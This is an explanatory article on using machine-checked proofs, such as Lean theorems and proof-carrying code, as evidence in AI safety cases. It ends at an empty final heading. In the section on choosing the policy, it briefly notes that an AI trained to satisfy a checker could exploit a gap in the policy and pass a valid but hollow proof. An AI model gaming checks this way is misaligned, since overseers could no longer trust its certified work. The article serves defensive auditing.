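# Machine-checkable certificates as evidence in AI safety cases

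## Safety cases, proofs and proof checkers

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have long written them in nuclear power, aviation and other industries where a failure can kill people, and since about 2024 AI companies and governments have taken an interest in writing them for AI systems. Most of the evidence in AI safety cases so far comes from testing. A machine-checkable certificate instead provides a proof about some part of the system, in enough detail that a computer program can verify each step. Such a proof can come close to certainty, but it usually covers only one component. The main difficulty in using certificates as safety evidence is working out how far they can support a claim about the whole system in use.

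### What goes into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The older practice in energy, petrochemicals and transport was to follow design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this practice, because a company could follow the rules without ever assessing the safety of its system as a whole. With a safety case, the system is instead presumed unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

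The usual way to lay one out has three parts, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe for AI. The claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. The evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. For a bank that wants to put an AI assistant in its customer chat, a very short safety case might read:

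- Claim: the assistant is safe enough to answer logged-in customers' questions about their own accounts, by text.
- Argument: serious harm would take either a payment the customer did not order or a leak of someone else's data, and the design prevents both.
- Evidence on payments: a machine-checked proof that the gateway in front of the payment system rejects every payment order from the assistant.
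- Evidence on leaks: a report on 20,000 test conversations in which testers tried to extract other customers' data.
- Limits: this version of the model, this gateway, no voice calls.

A real safety case can run to hundreds of pages. People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues complain that one published template for AI attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning in between. Buhl and colleagues want the developer to state what "safe enough" means. In their illustrative sketch, a risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million.

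The developer writes the safety case. An independent reviewer, such as an outside auditor, looks for holes in it, and decision-makers, such as the company's board or a regulator, read it along with the review. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Feakins and colleagues hold that a safety case should start with development and last until the system is retired, and they fault much of the AI work for covering only the moment of release. Lee and colleagues add that AI products often depend on a model that another company can update without notice. After such an update, a proof about the old version may not hold for the new one.

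### A theorem, a proof and a checker

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements together with their proofs. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts from about the smallest theorem possible:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

The theorem is named `one_plus_one`. The theorem statement, between the colon and the `:=`, is the exact formal claim, including the definitions of every symbol in it. The proof follows the `:=` and is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that a thing equals itself. The checker is the program that accepts or rejects the proof, and in a proof assistant such as Lean its core is called the kernel. The kernel computes the left side, gets 2, compares it with the right side and accepts the proof. If the statement were `1 + 1 = 3`, the kernel would find a mismatch and reject the proof.

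A certificate is a proof, or some other witness, attached to a precise claim and checkable by a program. (Regulators also issue documents called certificates, but those are approvals.) The checker's acceptance has a narrow meaning. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". If an author had quietly redefined `+`, Lean could accept a proof of the same line of text, but the statement proved would have a different meaning.

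A proof can be easy to check even when it was hard to find. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) explains the idea with a graph problem, restated here with dinner guests. A host has 200 guests and a list of pairs who are not on speaking terms, and wants to know whether two tables are enough to keep every such pair apart. If a program answers only "no", the host can't tell a right answer from a bug. A better program also returns evidence for its answer. For a "yes", the evidence is a seating plan, which the host checks against the list of pairs. For a "no", it is a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom is not on speaking terms with the next, such as Ann with Bob, Bob with Carol, and Carol with Ann. Neighbours in the ring must sit at different tables, so the tables alternate around it, and because the number is odd, the last guest ends up at the same table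 as the first, who is also a neighbour. The host can confirm this without knowing how the program found the ring, or that such a ring always exists when two tables are not enough.

That puzzle is quick to solve, but Fermat's Last Theorem took more than 350 years to prove. Fermat wrote around 1637 that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and it ran to 129 pages by the count of the AI company Anthropic. In August 2026, a team of agents running Anthropic's Claude model took eleven days to write a version in Lean that a computer can check. It contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The only Lean code that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents tried and abandoned routes that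 did not work, but the checker does not have to repeat that search. It needs no ingenuity because it only tests each step of the finished proof against a fixed list of rules, though doing so for 13 million lines may take a lot of computing.

The person relying on a proof therefore need not trust whoever produced it. In *Communicating and trusting proofs*, Miller imagines a marketplace on this basis. A company posts a theorem it needs about a safety-critical product and pays anyone, using any software, for a proof that the company's own checker accepts. The company must still make sure that the theorem it posted is the one it needs and that its checker is sound.

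A small checker is easier to inspect for errors. The teaching text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* presents a 234-line checker, which a careful programmer could read in a day. Working checkers are larger, and they do have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking an invalid proof as checked because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. The Lean Language Reference recommends running several independently written checkers on proofs from untrusted sources, in which it includes unreviewed AI-written proofs.

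### Tests, judgement and proof on the same property

Suppose we want to show that a routine sorts lists of numbers correctly. A tester would run it on samples. The textbook chapter Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* runs its routine on the first eleven digits of pi and gets them back sorted, which shows that the routine works for that list but leaves infinitely many others untested. An expert would read the code. Expert judgement covers more cases than any batch of samples, because the expert knows where such routines tend to go wrong, but it depends on the expert's attention and can be hard for anyone else to check.

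A finite proof covers every list of whole numbers by working up from small lists to large ones. The empty list is sorted, and inserting a number the way the routine does keeps a sorted list sorted, so lists of every length come out sorted. The theorem covers only lists of whole numbers, so it does not apply if someone later passes the routine a list of names.

TimSort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002, became the default sorting method in Java and on Android phones as well. It finds stretches of the list that are already in order, records their lengths and merges them. Its designers believed that checking a certain condition on the last three lengths guaranteed it for all of them, and they reserved memory accordingly. De Gouw and de Boer report that their group tried to prove the method correct and failed because this belief was false. The group then built an input that crashed the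 program. For the Java version of the time, the smallest such input held some 67 million items, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it. Checking the last four lengths fixed the fault, and the proof of the repaired version took more than two million inference steps.

The sorting example shows the value of proof, but sorting is a favourable case because everyone agrees on what "sorted" means and can write it down. Nobody writes a large AI model line by line to a full description of its intended behaviour. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that AI safety cases most commonly support conditional claims with empirical evidence. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods will work for general-purpose neural networks at all, because people have long questioned whether these methods are practical even for much simpler software. This doubt applies less to proofs about the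 ordinary software around a model, such as the bank's gateway.

### A proved routine in an unproved payroll program

A company pays 3,000 people with a payroll program. The program reads timesheets, calculates each person's pay, sorts the pay records by employee number, matches the sorted records against a list of bank accounts, and writes a file of payments. The only proof about the program shows that its sorting routine is correct.

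The specification is the formal description of what the routine should do, against which someone proved it correct. Software Foundations requires two things of a sorting routine *f*, for every list *l*:

*f*(*l*) is a permutation of *l*, and *f*(*l*) is sorted.

Both halves of the specification are necessary. A routine that always returned an empty list would meet the second half but leave everyone unpaid, and one that returned its input unchanged would meet the first without sorting anything. Even together, the two halves may not be enough for the payroll. If an employee has two records this month, an original and a correction, the program might pay whatever amount appears in the record that comes later in the sorted list. Sorting by employee number allows the two records to come out in either order, so the routine could swap them and still meet its specification, and the employee would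 get the wrong amount.

The trusted base is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be correct for its conclusion to hold. For the sorting routine, it includes the checker and the logic behind it. If the proof is about source code, it also includes the compiler, the operating system and the processor. McConnell and colleagues observe that, strictly speaking, verifying a program means verifying that whole stack. Most projects prove less and trust the rest, which is reasonable as long as they document what they trust.

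The verification boundary separates the parts of a system that checked proofs cover from the parts that people trust without them. In the payroll program, only the sorting routine is inside the boundary. The timesheet reader, the pay calculation and the payment file are all outside. Problems often arise at the boundary because a proof normally assumes something about what the routine receives, which programmers call a precondition. Here the precondition might be that no other part of the program alters the list during sorting, which the proof cannot enforce.

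"Every employee receives the right pay on payday" is a system-level claim, meaning a claim about the whole system in use rather than one component. The sorting theorem supplies one premise, but the claim also needs correct hours, tax tables and bank details, for which the company has only tests and experience. If sorting faults had caused one payroll error in fifty, perfect sorting would prevent at most about 2 percent of errors. Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a theorem helps a safety case only to the extent that it lowers one or the other.

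### Two certification regimes

Certifiers in computer security and aviation have had to decide how much weight to give such proofs as evidence. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has assurance levels from EAL1 to EAL7. A laboratory examines the product against a written statement of its security claims, and the highest levels require formal, mathematical descriptions of the design.

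In aviation software certification, a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts an aircraft's software as part of approving the aircraft. The main guidance document, DO-178C, defines software levels from A to E based on how bad the effects of a failure could be. Developers are expected to provide more evidence the worse those effects are.

### What to ask of any certificate

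Whether or not either regime applies, a reader of a safety case that contains a certificate should be able to answer five questions about the certificate. The bank's gateway proof shows why each question matters.

- What does the theorem state? Perhaps that the gateway rejects every message of the type "payment". If a standing order travels as a different type of message, the theorem does not cover it.
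- Of what object does it hold? It could be the source code, the compiled program now running at the bank, or a simplified model of either.
- Under which assumptions? One must be that the assistant has no other route to the payment system.
- Which checker accepted the proof, in which version, and who ran it?
- How does it bear on harm? The theorem rules out payments that the assistant sends itself. The assistant could still give a customer bad advice that leads them to send their savings to a fraudster, and the gateway would let that payment through, because the order came from the customer.

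## How proof-carrying code splits the work between producer and checker

Users sometimes want to run their own code inside an operating system's kernel, the central program that controls the whole machine (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). A typical example is a packet filter, a short routine that decides whether a given application should receive each packet arriving from the network. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious filter there could overwrite any part of memory. A digital signature would not help much, because it shows who wrote the filter but not whether the filter is safe.

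In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that whoever writes a packet filter should supply a proof that it is safe. The operating system checks the proof once and then runs the filter at full speed. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code.

### From the policy to a checked proof

The operating system is the consumer of the code, and the filter's author is the producer. The consumer first publishes a safety policy, which has three parts. A formula generator turns any machine code into a logical formula that is true only if the code is safe. A set of proof rules defines the steps a proof may use. A precondition describes the state that the consumer guarantees when it starts the code.

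The producer writes the filter, runs the generator on it, proves the resulting formula and sends the filter with the proof. The consumer then runs the generator again on the code it received and checks the proof against that formula. The theorem statement always comes from the consumer, so a producer can't pass the check with a valid proof of some easier theorem. If someone alters the code on the way, the formula will usually change and the old proof will fail. If the proof still passes, the altered code is safe too.

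For packet filters, the policy allows reading from the packet and from 16 bytes of scratch memory, and writing only to the scratch memory. Jumps may only go forward, so every filter finishes, and certain registers are off limits. The precondition puts the packet's address in register r1 and its length in r2, and promises a length of at least 64 bytes. The processor, a DEC Alpha, reads eight bytes at a time from addresses divisible by eight, so the part of the precondition about reading packets is:

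for every *i*, if 0 ≤ *i* < r2 and *i* is a multiple of 8, then rd(r1 + *i*)

Here rd(*a*) means the eight bytes at address *a* are safe to read. The short filter below, made up for illustration, tests whether a packet uses the Internet Protocol (IP). IP packets carry a type number in bytes 12 and 13, which this processor reads as 8.

```
LDQ  r4, 8(r1)       read bytes 8 to 15 of the packet into r4
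SRL  r4, 32, r4      shift right, dropping bytes 8 to 11
AND  r4, 65535, r4   keep only bytes 12 and 13
SUBQ r4, 8, r0       r0 is now 0 if the packet is IP
RET                  return r0
```

The generator works backwards from the last instruction. At `RET` the formula is whatever the policy demands of the final state. This policy demands nothing, so the formula is just "true". For an arithmetic instruction, the generator takes the formula for the next instruction and replaces the register's name with its newly computed value. "True" mentions no registers, so the three arithmetic instructions leave it alone. For a load, the generator adds the condition that the address is readable. The complete formula is:

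for all values of the registers and memory, precondition ⇒ rd(r1 + 8)

The producer proves rd(r1 + 8) by setting *i* to 8 in the precondition. This is allowed because 8 is a multiple of 8 and is less than r2, which is at least 64. If the filter read from offset 64 instead, the producer could not prove the corresponding formula, because a packet of exactly 64 bytes meets the precondition but has nothing at that offset. The filter could still read there if it first checked that r2 is greater than 64, because the generator's rule for branches lets the producer use the result of the check in the proof.

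Necula and Lee justify the generator with a theorem about an idealised processor that checks every memory access and gets stuck at any forbidden one. If the formula has a proof and the code starts in a state that meets the precondition, the idealised processor never gets stuck. The real processor makes no such checks, but they are unnecessary because the proof shows they would always succeed.

The theorem covers only the properties the policy specifies. If the `SUBQ` line contained 9 instead of 8, the filter would fail to recognise any IP packet, but the generator would produce the same formula and the same proof would pass.

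### The packet-filter experiments

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and measured what the proofs cost.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
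| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The theorem prover, "admittedly a toy", took 5 to 10 seconds per filter once it was given some facts about arithmetic. The proof checker was about five pages of C.

They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University and compared them with three other ways of making filters safe. The BSD Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs, was about ten times slower. The proved filters were also faster than versions in Modula-3, a safe programming language, and about 25 percent faster than versions made safe by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code. Checking the proof takes extra time before a filter first runs. The TCP filter made up that time after 1,200 packets compared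 with BPF and after 28,000 compared with fault isolation, or roughly one second and half a minute of that network's traffic.

The comparison with fault isolation is the most informative because both versions started from the same hand-written code. They were not fully equivalent, since the fault-isolated filters could read a whole 2,048-byte block whatever the packet's length. Much of the gap with BPF comes from interpretation overhead, and some of the gap with Modula-3 probably comes from hand-tuning.

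All four filters were short and had no loops. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that holds each time the loop starts again. The prover could not find invariants by itself, so Necula and Lee had to write them by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine. They considered this the main obstacle to automating proofs for assembly language.

### Compilers that write the proofs

A compiler already has much information about the code it produces, including many of the invariants. *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes Touchstone, a compiler for a safe subset of C. Touchstone passes its loop invariants and type information to a separate certifier, which either proves that the machine code respects types and memory limits or points to a possible violation.

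The producer and checker together form a certifying algorithm, the computer science term for programs like the dinner-guest program. A certifying compiler can contain bugs, and its developers can keep changing it without redoing a large correctness proof.

On eight test programs, the proofs averaged 2.5 times the size of the code. Compiling took 72 percent of the total time, finding the proofs took 22 percent, and checking them took about 3 percent. The compiled programs ran about 10 percent faster than those from the GNU C compiler and 12 percent slower than those from the manufacturer's compiler, though Necula and Lee had favoured programs in which removing run-time checks would make a difference. They say the certifier caught many compiler errors during development. It missed one error because the resulting code was wrong but still type-safe.

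### Shrinking what the consumer must trust

The safety guarantee depends on the consumer's tools being correct, but not the producer's. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, pointed out that the formula generator in one implementation had grown to 23,000 lines of C. A bug there would lead the consumer to check a proof of the wrong formula. The proof rules also included many rules about types, which the designers had shown to be sound only on paper, sometimes for simplified versions.

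Wu, Appel and Stump (2003) report in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* that League and two colleagues had shown that one of the typing rules in SpecialJ, a proof-carrying code system for Java, was unsound. If a rule is unsound, a checker that works perfectly can still accept an unsafe program, because every step of the proof follows the published rules.

Rules for an object-oriented language like Java are easy to get wrong. *Typed compilation of objects* (League, 2003) gives the example of a method call, where the compiled code looks up the method in a table attached to an object and then passes that object to the method. If the code passes a different object, the method may treat a plain number stored in that object as a memory address. Both objects may have the same declared type, so a rule that compares only declared types would allow the call.

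To fix this, Appel took the typing rules and the generator out of the trusted base. Foundational proof-carrying code starts from ordinary mathematical logic and a definition of what each machine instruction does. An add instruction, for example, puts the sum of two registers in a third and leaves everything else unchanged. A load also requires the address to be readable. A program is safe if, wherever the consumer loads it in memory, the definitions allow a next step from every state it reaches. The producer may still use typing rules as shortcuts but must first prove each one from these definitions. An unsound rule would have no proof, so the consumer would reject it.

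*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes such a system, built for the Sparc processor with fewer than 2,700 trusted lines of code. Wu and colleagues count about 26,000 in the earlier design. According to Appel and colleagues, early Java-enabled browsers averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, which is only a crude guide, the earlier design would contain eight or nine such bugs and the new one about one. Only 803 of the trusted lines were the proof checker itself. Most of the rest defined the Sparc's instructions and what "safe" means, and if those definitions contained an error, the checker would still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

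The drawback was that the proofs could be 1,000 times as large as the program. The most compact encoding for the earlier design needed only about an eighth of the program's size, not counting some Java files it also used. Wu and colleagues combined most of the benefits of both designs by having the producer send a type-checking procedure once, with a proof that the procedure is sound, followed by short hints for each program. The model behind that soundness proof took about 100,000 lines, none of which the consumer had to trust. The trusted base grew by only 366 lines, and the system checked a program of 1,816 instructions in about two seconds.

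### Extensions to the Linux kernel

Linux runs users' extensions in its kernel through eBPF, a descendant of the BSD Packet Filter, but it does not normally require proofs. Instead, a kernel program called the verifier analyses each extension and rejects any it can't show to be safe. The consumer therefore does all the reasoning and has to trust a large, complicated analyser. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes a tool, applied to 16 kernel versions, that translates part of the verifier's code into logical formulas and checks whether its calculations are sound. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) calls the verifier a liability, both because it has bugs and because extensions may call kernel helper functions that it does not examine. In safety-case terms, these functions lie outside the verification boundary, but an extension that calls them still passes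 as verified.

The verifier also rejects some safe extensions because it approximates. In November 2025, Sun, in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed letting software outside the kernel supply a proof when the verifier can't show that an extension is safe. The verifier sends out the exact condition it needs proved. A solver outside the kernel, which may have more than 500,000 lines of code, looks for a proof, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel checks it.

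In Sun's example, an extension computes a number that can only be 0 or −134. One branch runs only if the number is −136, so it can never run. The verifier tracks ranges and individual bits, which isn't precise enough to rule out −136, so it rejects the extension because of a fault in that branch. The solver's proof that the branch is unreachable has 715 steps and is about 17 kilobytes.

With such proofs, Linux could accept 403 of 512 extensions that the verifier had rejected. The largest proof was 8.4 megabytes and took up to three seconds to check. The collection had held some 1,500 files, but Sun explained that many were compiled from the same source code with different settings, and that 512 remained after removing duplicates. Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, remarked that many of the failures were similar. The 79 percent success rate may therefore not carry over to the extensions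 that developers actually write. Sun's design also keeps the verifier in the trusted base, because the verifier determines which condition needs a proof.

### Certificates for controllers and AI answers

*Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2025) uses the term "certifiable machine learning" for AI systems that produce a verifiable certificate with each result. For a controller, the certificate can be a boundary that the controlled system never crosses.

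Consider a heated tank that is *T* degrees warmer than the room. Each minute it loses a tenth of that difference, and a neural network adds *u*(*T*) degrees, at most 5. The tank starts at 30 or below and becomes dangerous above 35. If the proposed boundary is 30, the checker has to establish that

0.9*T* + *u*(*T*) ≤ 30 for every *T* ≤ 30.

Up to about 27.7 degrees, this holds whatever the network outputs, because even the full 5 degrees would not take the tank past 30. From there up to 30 degrees, the checker has to examine the network and confirm that its output is small enough, at most 3 degrees when *T* is 30.

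With dozens of variables instead of one, a suitable boundary is hard to find, so engineers can train a second neural network to propose one. Nobody has to trust the training, because a bad proposal fails the check. However, the check depends on the equation for the tank. If someone insulated the tank so that it lost only a twentieth of the difference each minute, an output of 3 degrees at the boundary would raise the tank to 31.5 degrees, and the old certificate would no longer apply.

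*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to the answers of language models. In this scheme, called proof-carrying output, a named authority such as a tax office publishes a precise rule for which outputs are permitted for each input. The AI system returns an answer with a proof that the answer satisfies the rule, and an independent program checks the proof. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer, proof, checker version and time in a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. An auditor can later ask to see the proof. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax computation, the compliance of self-driving vehicles and the transparency of recommendations.

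The rules must be ones a computer can decide, and for many of them, including simple tax sums, the user could compute the answer directly. The proof adds more when that computation is demanding. Avni and colleagues present the ledger as their main contribution to security. They exclude free-form prose, which is most of what language models produce, as well as the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the rule. If a taxpayer leaves out half their income, the system can return a valid proof for the wrong amount of tax.

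### Choosing the policy

In all of these schemes, a consumer with a sound checker can accept work from a careless or hostile producer. This is useful for AI safety cases, where the producer may itself be an AI system that nobody fully understands. The consumer still has to choose a policy that rules out the relevant harm and ensure that the host environment correctly implements its part of that policy. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felten, 2001) treats the host's correctness as a separate problem. For example, if the operating system passed the IP filter a packet of only 8 bytes, the filter would read past the end of it, despite its valid proof.

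The guarantee also depends on the consumer's model of the machine. Necula and Lee left the processor's cache and timing out of their idealised model to keep it simple enough to trust, so their theorem doesn't cover an attacker who works out secrets from how long memory reads take.

Gaps in the policy become more dangerous when the producer is hostile. Suppose the bank buys its gateway from an outside vendor, and the bank's policy mentions only messages of type "payment". An honest vendor would probably block standing orders too, because it understands what the bank wants. A dishonest one could notice the gap and let them through with a valid proof. An AI system trained to produce whatever the checker accepts might find the same gap without any intent to deceive. Someone at the bank has to compare the policy with every way that money can leave an account, because a better checker can't fix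 a gap in the policy.

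## Checking the theorem's wording and the proof

An auditor should read a certificate's theorem before checking its proof, because a correct proof of the wrong statement doesn't support the safety case.

### Theorems that are true but empty

Suppose the bank's vendor proves the following about its gateway, with all amounts being whole numbers from zero up:

for every order, if limit = 0 and amount < limit, then the gateway rejects the order

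One engineer could have set the limit to zero because the assistant may not spend anything, and another could have written "amount < limit" because larger orders go to a different system. But no amount is less than zero, so no order meets both conditions. The theorem is therefore vacuously true of every gateway, including one that pays whatever the assistant asks. The contradiction is easy to see here but could be very hard to see among forty assumptions.

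A theorem is also vacuous if it is about a set with no members. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria give an example in *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021), their rules for security proofs in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). A programmer defines a tree as a value with two smaller trees attached, but forgets to allow an empty tree to start from, so nobody can ever build one. "Every tree is balanced" and "every tree is unbalanced" are then both theorems.

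A wrong definition can do the same damage. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. This makes the following theorem very easy to prove:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance payment : Nat) :
    balance - payment ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

An account with £50 that pays out £80 is £30 overdrawn, but truncated subtraction, which gives 0 in place of any negative number, says it has £0 left. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) used this feature to "prove" Goldbach's conjecture, the unsolved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The Lean statement required a truncated difference to be zero when it should have required two numbers to be equal, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 up. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because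 the statement as written is true. However, 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested.

Some mistakes make a statement too strong instead. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it doesn't exclude zero (0³ + 0³ = 0³). People usually notice an error like this because they can't prove the statement. Errors that weaken a statement are more dangerous in a safety case because they make the statement easier to prove.

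### How often statements are wrong

The best data come from benchmarks, the collections of problems on which developers test AI provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of them, the tools also certified that something was wrong, for example by producing a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other.

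Neither number is an error rate. Several of the versions are copies of the same benchmark, so one faulty problem can count many times. Most findings are warnings about risky patterns, such as 1,518 divisions with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero (Lean defines 2/0 as 0), and some of these are harmless. Half of the certified problems come from a single benchmark, ProverBench, whose files contained 199 axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof).

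One vacuous problem in the audit concerned the shortest period of a repeating sequence. It assumed that no number smaller than *N* is a period. In Lean, "smaller than *N*" includes zero, and under the definition used, every sequence has period zero. No sequence could satisfy the assumption, so any conclusion could be proved from it.

Automatic checks miss statements that are coherent but mean the wrong thing. *Ground False*, a closer audit of one benchmark, reports that 28 percent of the 367 statements it covered were mathematically false and another 27 percent were not false but did not match the original problem. In *From 67% to 97%*, the GitHub user igorrivin (2026) tested an AI prover called Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced a complete, checked proof for 97.6 percent of them, but only 67.3 percent of the Lean statements were correct.

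People often use language models to translate benchmark problems into formal statements in bulk, so a company should do better with one theorem that matters to it. But the benchmark auditors could compare each statement with a textbook problem, while anyone checking the theorem about the bank's gateway can compare it only with the bank's own idea of what could go wrong.

Language models can help with the reading. On 92 labeled problems, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that an older model, GPT-5.2, caught 91 percent of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. It can therefore help a person decide where to look first. *ProofGate* combines four automatic checks, including a search for a counterexample to the statement.

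### Long definitions and missing theorems

The definitions behind a theorem statement can be very long. According to Xena, stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which human experts review. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced in October 2026, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

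The post calls Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for the classification, which gives an exact list of groups, because a mistake in defining one group would probably make the list wrong and the theorem unprovable. The same reasoning does not work for the bank, because "The gateway rejects every payment order" becomes easier to prove as the definition of a payment order gets narrower. A successful proof is therefore no evidence that the definition is broad enough.

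Sometimes the theorem that matters is missing from the code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the accompanying Lean theorem is only a corollary of that conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did. An auditor should compare the sentence from the safety case with the formal statement clause by clause.

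### Asking for an example that fits the assumptions

ANSSI and Inria's rules require developers to show that their assumptions don't contradict each other. To do this, developers must supply a model, a concrete and possibly trivial example in which all the assumptions hold. They must also prove that each type they define has at least one member, or justify at length the lack of a proof. Evaluators must check that the main theorems don't refer to "all" or "some" members of a type without a proof that it has any.

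Their worked example is a system in which digital tokens permit actions and a program can merge two tokens into one. It assumes that:

- the order and grouping of merges make no difference;
- a merged token permits whatever either of the original tokens permitted;
- it permits nothing that both of them refused.

In ANSSI and Inria's model, tokens and actions are ordinary numbers. A token permits an action if it is at least as large as the action, and merging two tokens keeps the larger one. For example, tokens 3 and 5 merge into 5, which permits action 4, as token 5 did, and refuses action 7, as both did. All the assumptions hold in this model, so they can't be contradictory.

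For the last assumption, the document should prove that an action above both tokens is also above the merged one. Instead, it states that an action *below* both tokens is below the merged one. That is also true, and a checker would accept a proof of it, but it has no bearing on actions that the tokens refuse. National experts got the direction of an inequality wrong in a small example about avoiding such errors, so an auditor should expect similar mistakes in real submissions.

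Under this rule, the model doesn't have to resemble the product, so it shows that the assumptions are consistent but not whether they hold at the bank. If the gateway's assumptions can be met only on a day when the assistant sends no messages, they are consistent but the theorem is useless. The auditor should therefore ask for an example in which the assistant sends at least one payment order. It is also worth replacing the gateway with one that approves everything and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the theorem doesn't depend on what the gateway blocks.

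### Four levels of checking in Lean

After confirming that the theorem's statement is right, the auditor can check the proof. The Lean Language Reference describes four checks of increasing strength. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. Unreviewed AI-written proofs count as malicious, regardless of intent.

| Check | What it guards against | What the auditor still trusts |
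|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Errors and gaps in the proof of this theorem | Every imported file, including any gaps or axioms in it |
| List of axioms | Gaps and extra axioms anywhere in the chain of results | The honesty of the people who wrote the imported libraries |
| Re-checking the stored proofs with lean4checker | Code that slips a theorem in without showing it to the kernel | The format of the stored files, and the safety of the computer that built them |
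| comparator, with several kernels | Deliberate tricks, and bugs that only some of the kernels have | The reference statement, Lean's logic, the sandbox and comparator itself |

Checking the list of axioms takes little effort and catches many problems. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof, and the editor marks can still appear on a theorem that depends on an unfinished one. Lean records each gap as an axiom, so it appears in the list. Only three axioms are standard. Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem received the editor marks, but its list contained a fourth axiom, which lets Lean accept the result of compiled code without proof. The bug behind the false proof was outside the kernel. Lean's developers merged a fix for its memory-safety part about three hours after the report and corrected the rest within five days.

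To use comparator, the auditor or customer writes a file containing the theorem statement and all its definitions, with `sorry` where the proof should go. The producer returns a file with the proof filled in. Comparator builds it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep hostile code away from the rest of the computer. It then checks that the theorem statements in the two files match, including all definitions, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every selected kernel accepts the proof. Proof-carrying code divides the work in the same way, with the consumer always supplying the theorem.

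ANSSI and Inria's rules for Common Criteria evaluations include many of the same requirements, divided between developers and evaluators. Developers may not leave gaps in their proofs. They must list the logical axioms they use, all of which must come from a set part of the standard library. They must identify their Coq version and hand over every outside library they use. Evaluators print the assumptions behind each key theorem and run `coqchk`, a separate program that re-checks the compiled files. If it finds an inconsistency, the related part of the evaluation fails. Evaluators must also confirm that no known critical bug in that Coq version affects the features the proof uses, and review any library the French certification body doesn't already know.

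The two sets of guidance have different gaps. Lean's levels don't require showing that the assumptions can hold, so the auditor would have to add that requirement. The French rules don't require a second, independently written kernel or a sandbox. They date from 2021, when people wrote most proofs, and mainly address accidental inconsistencies.

### False proofs that passed in 2026

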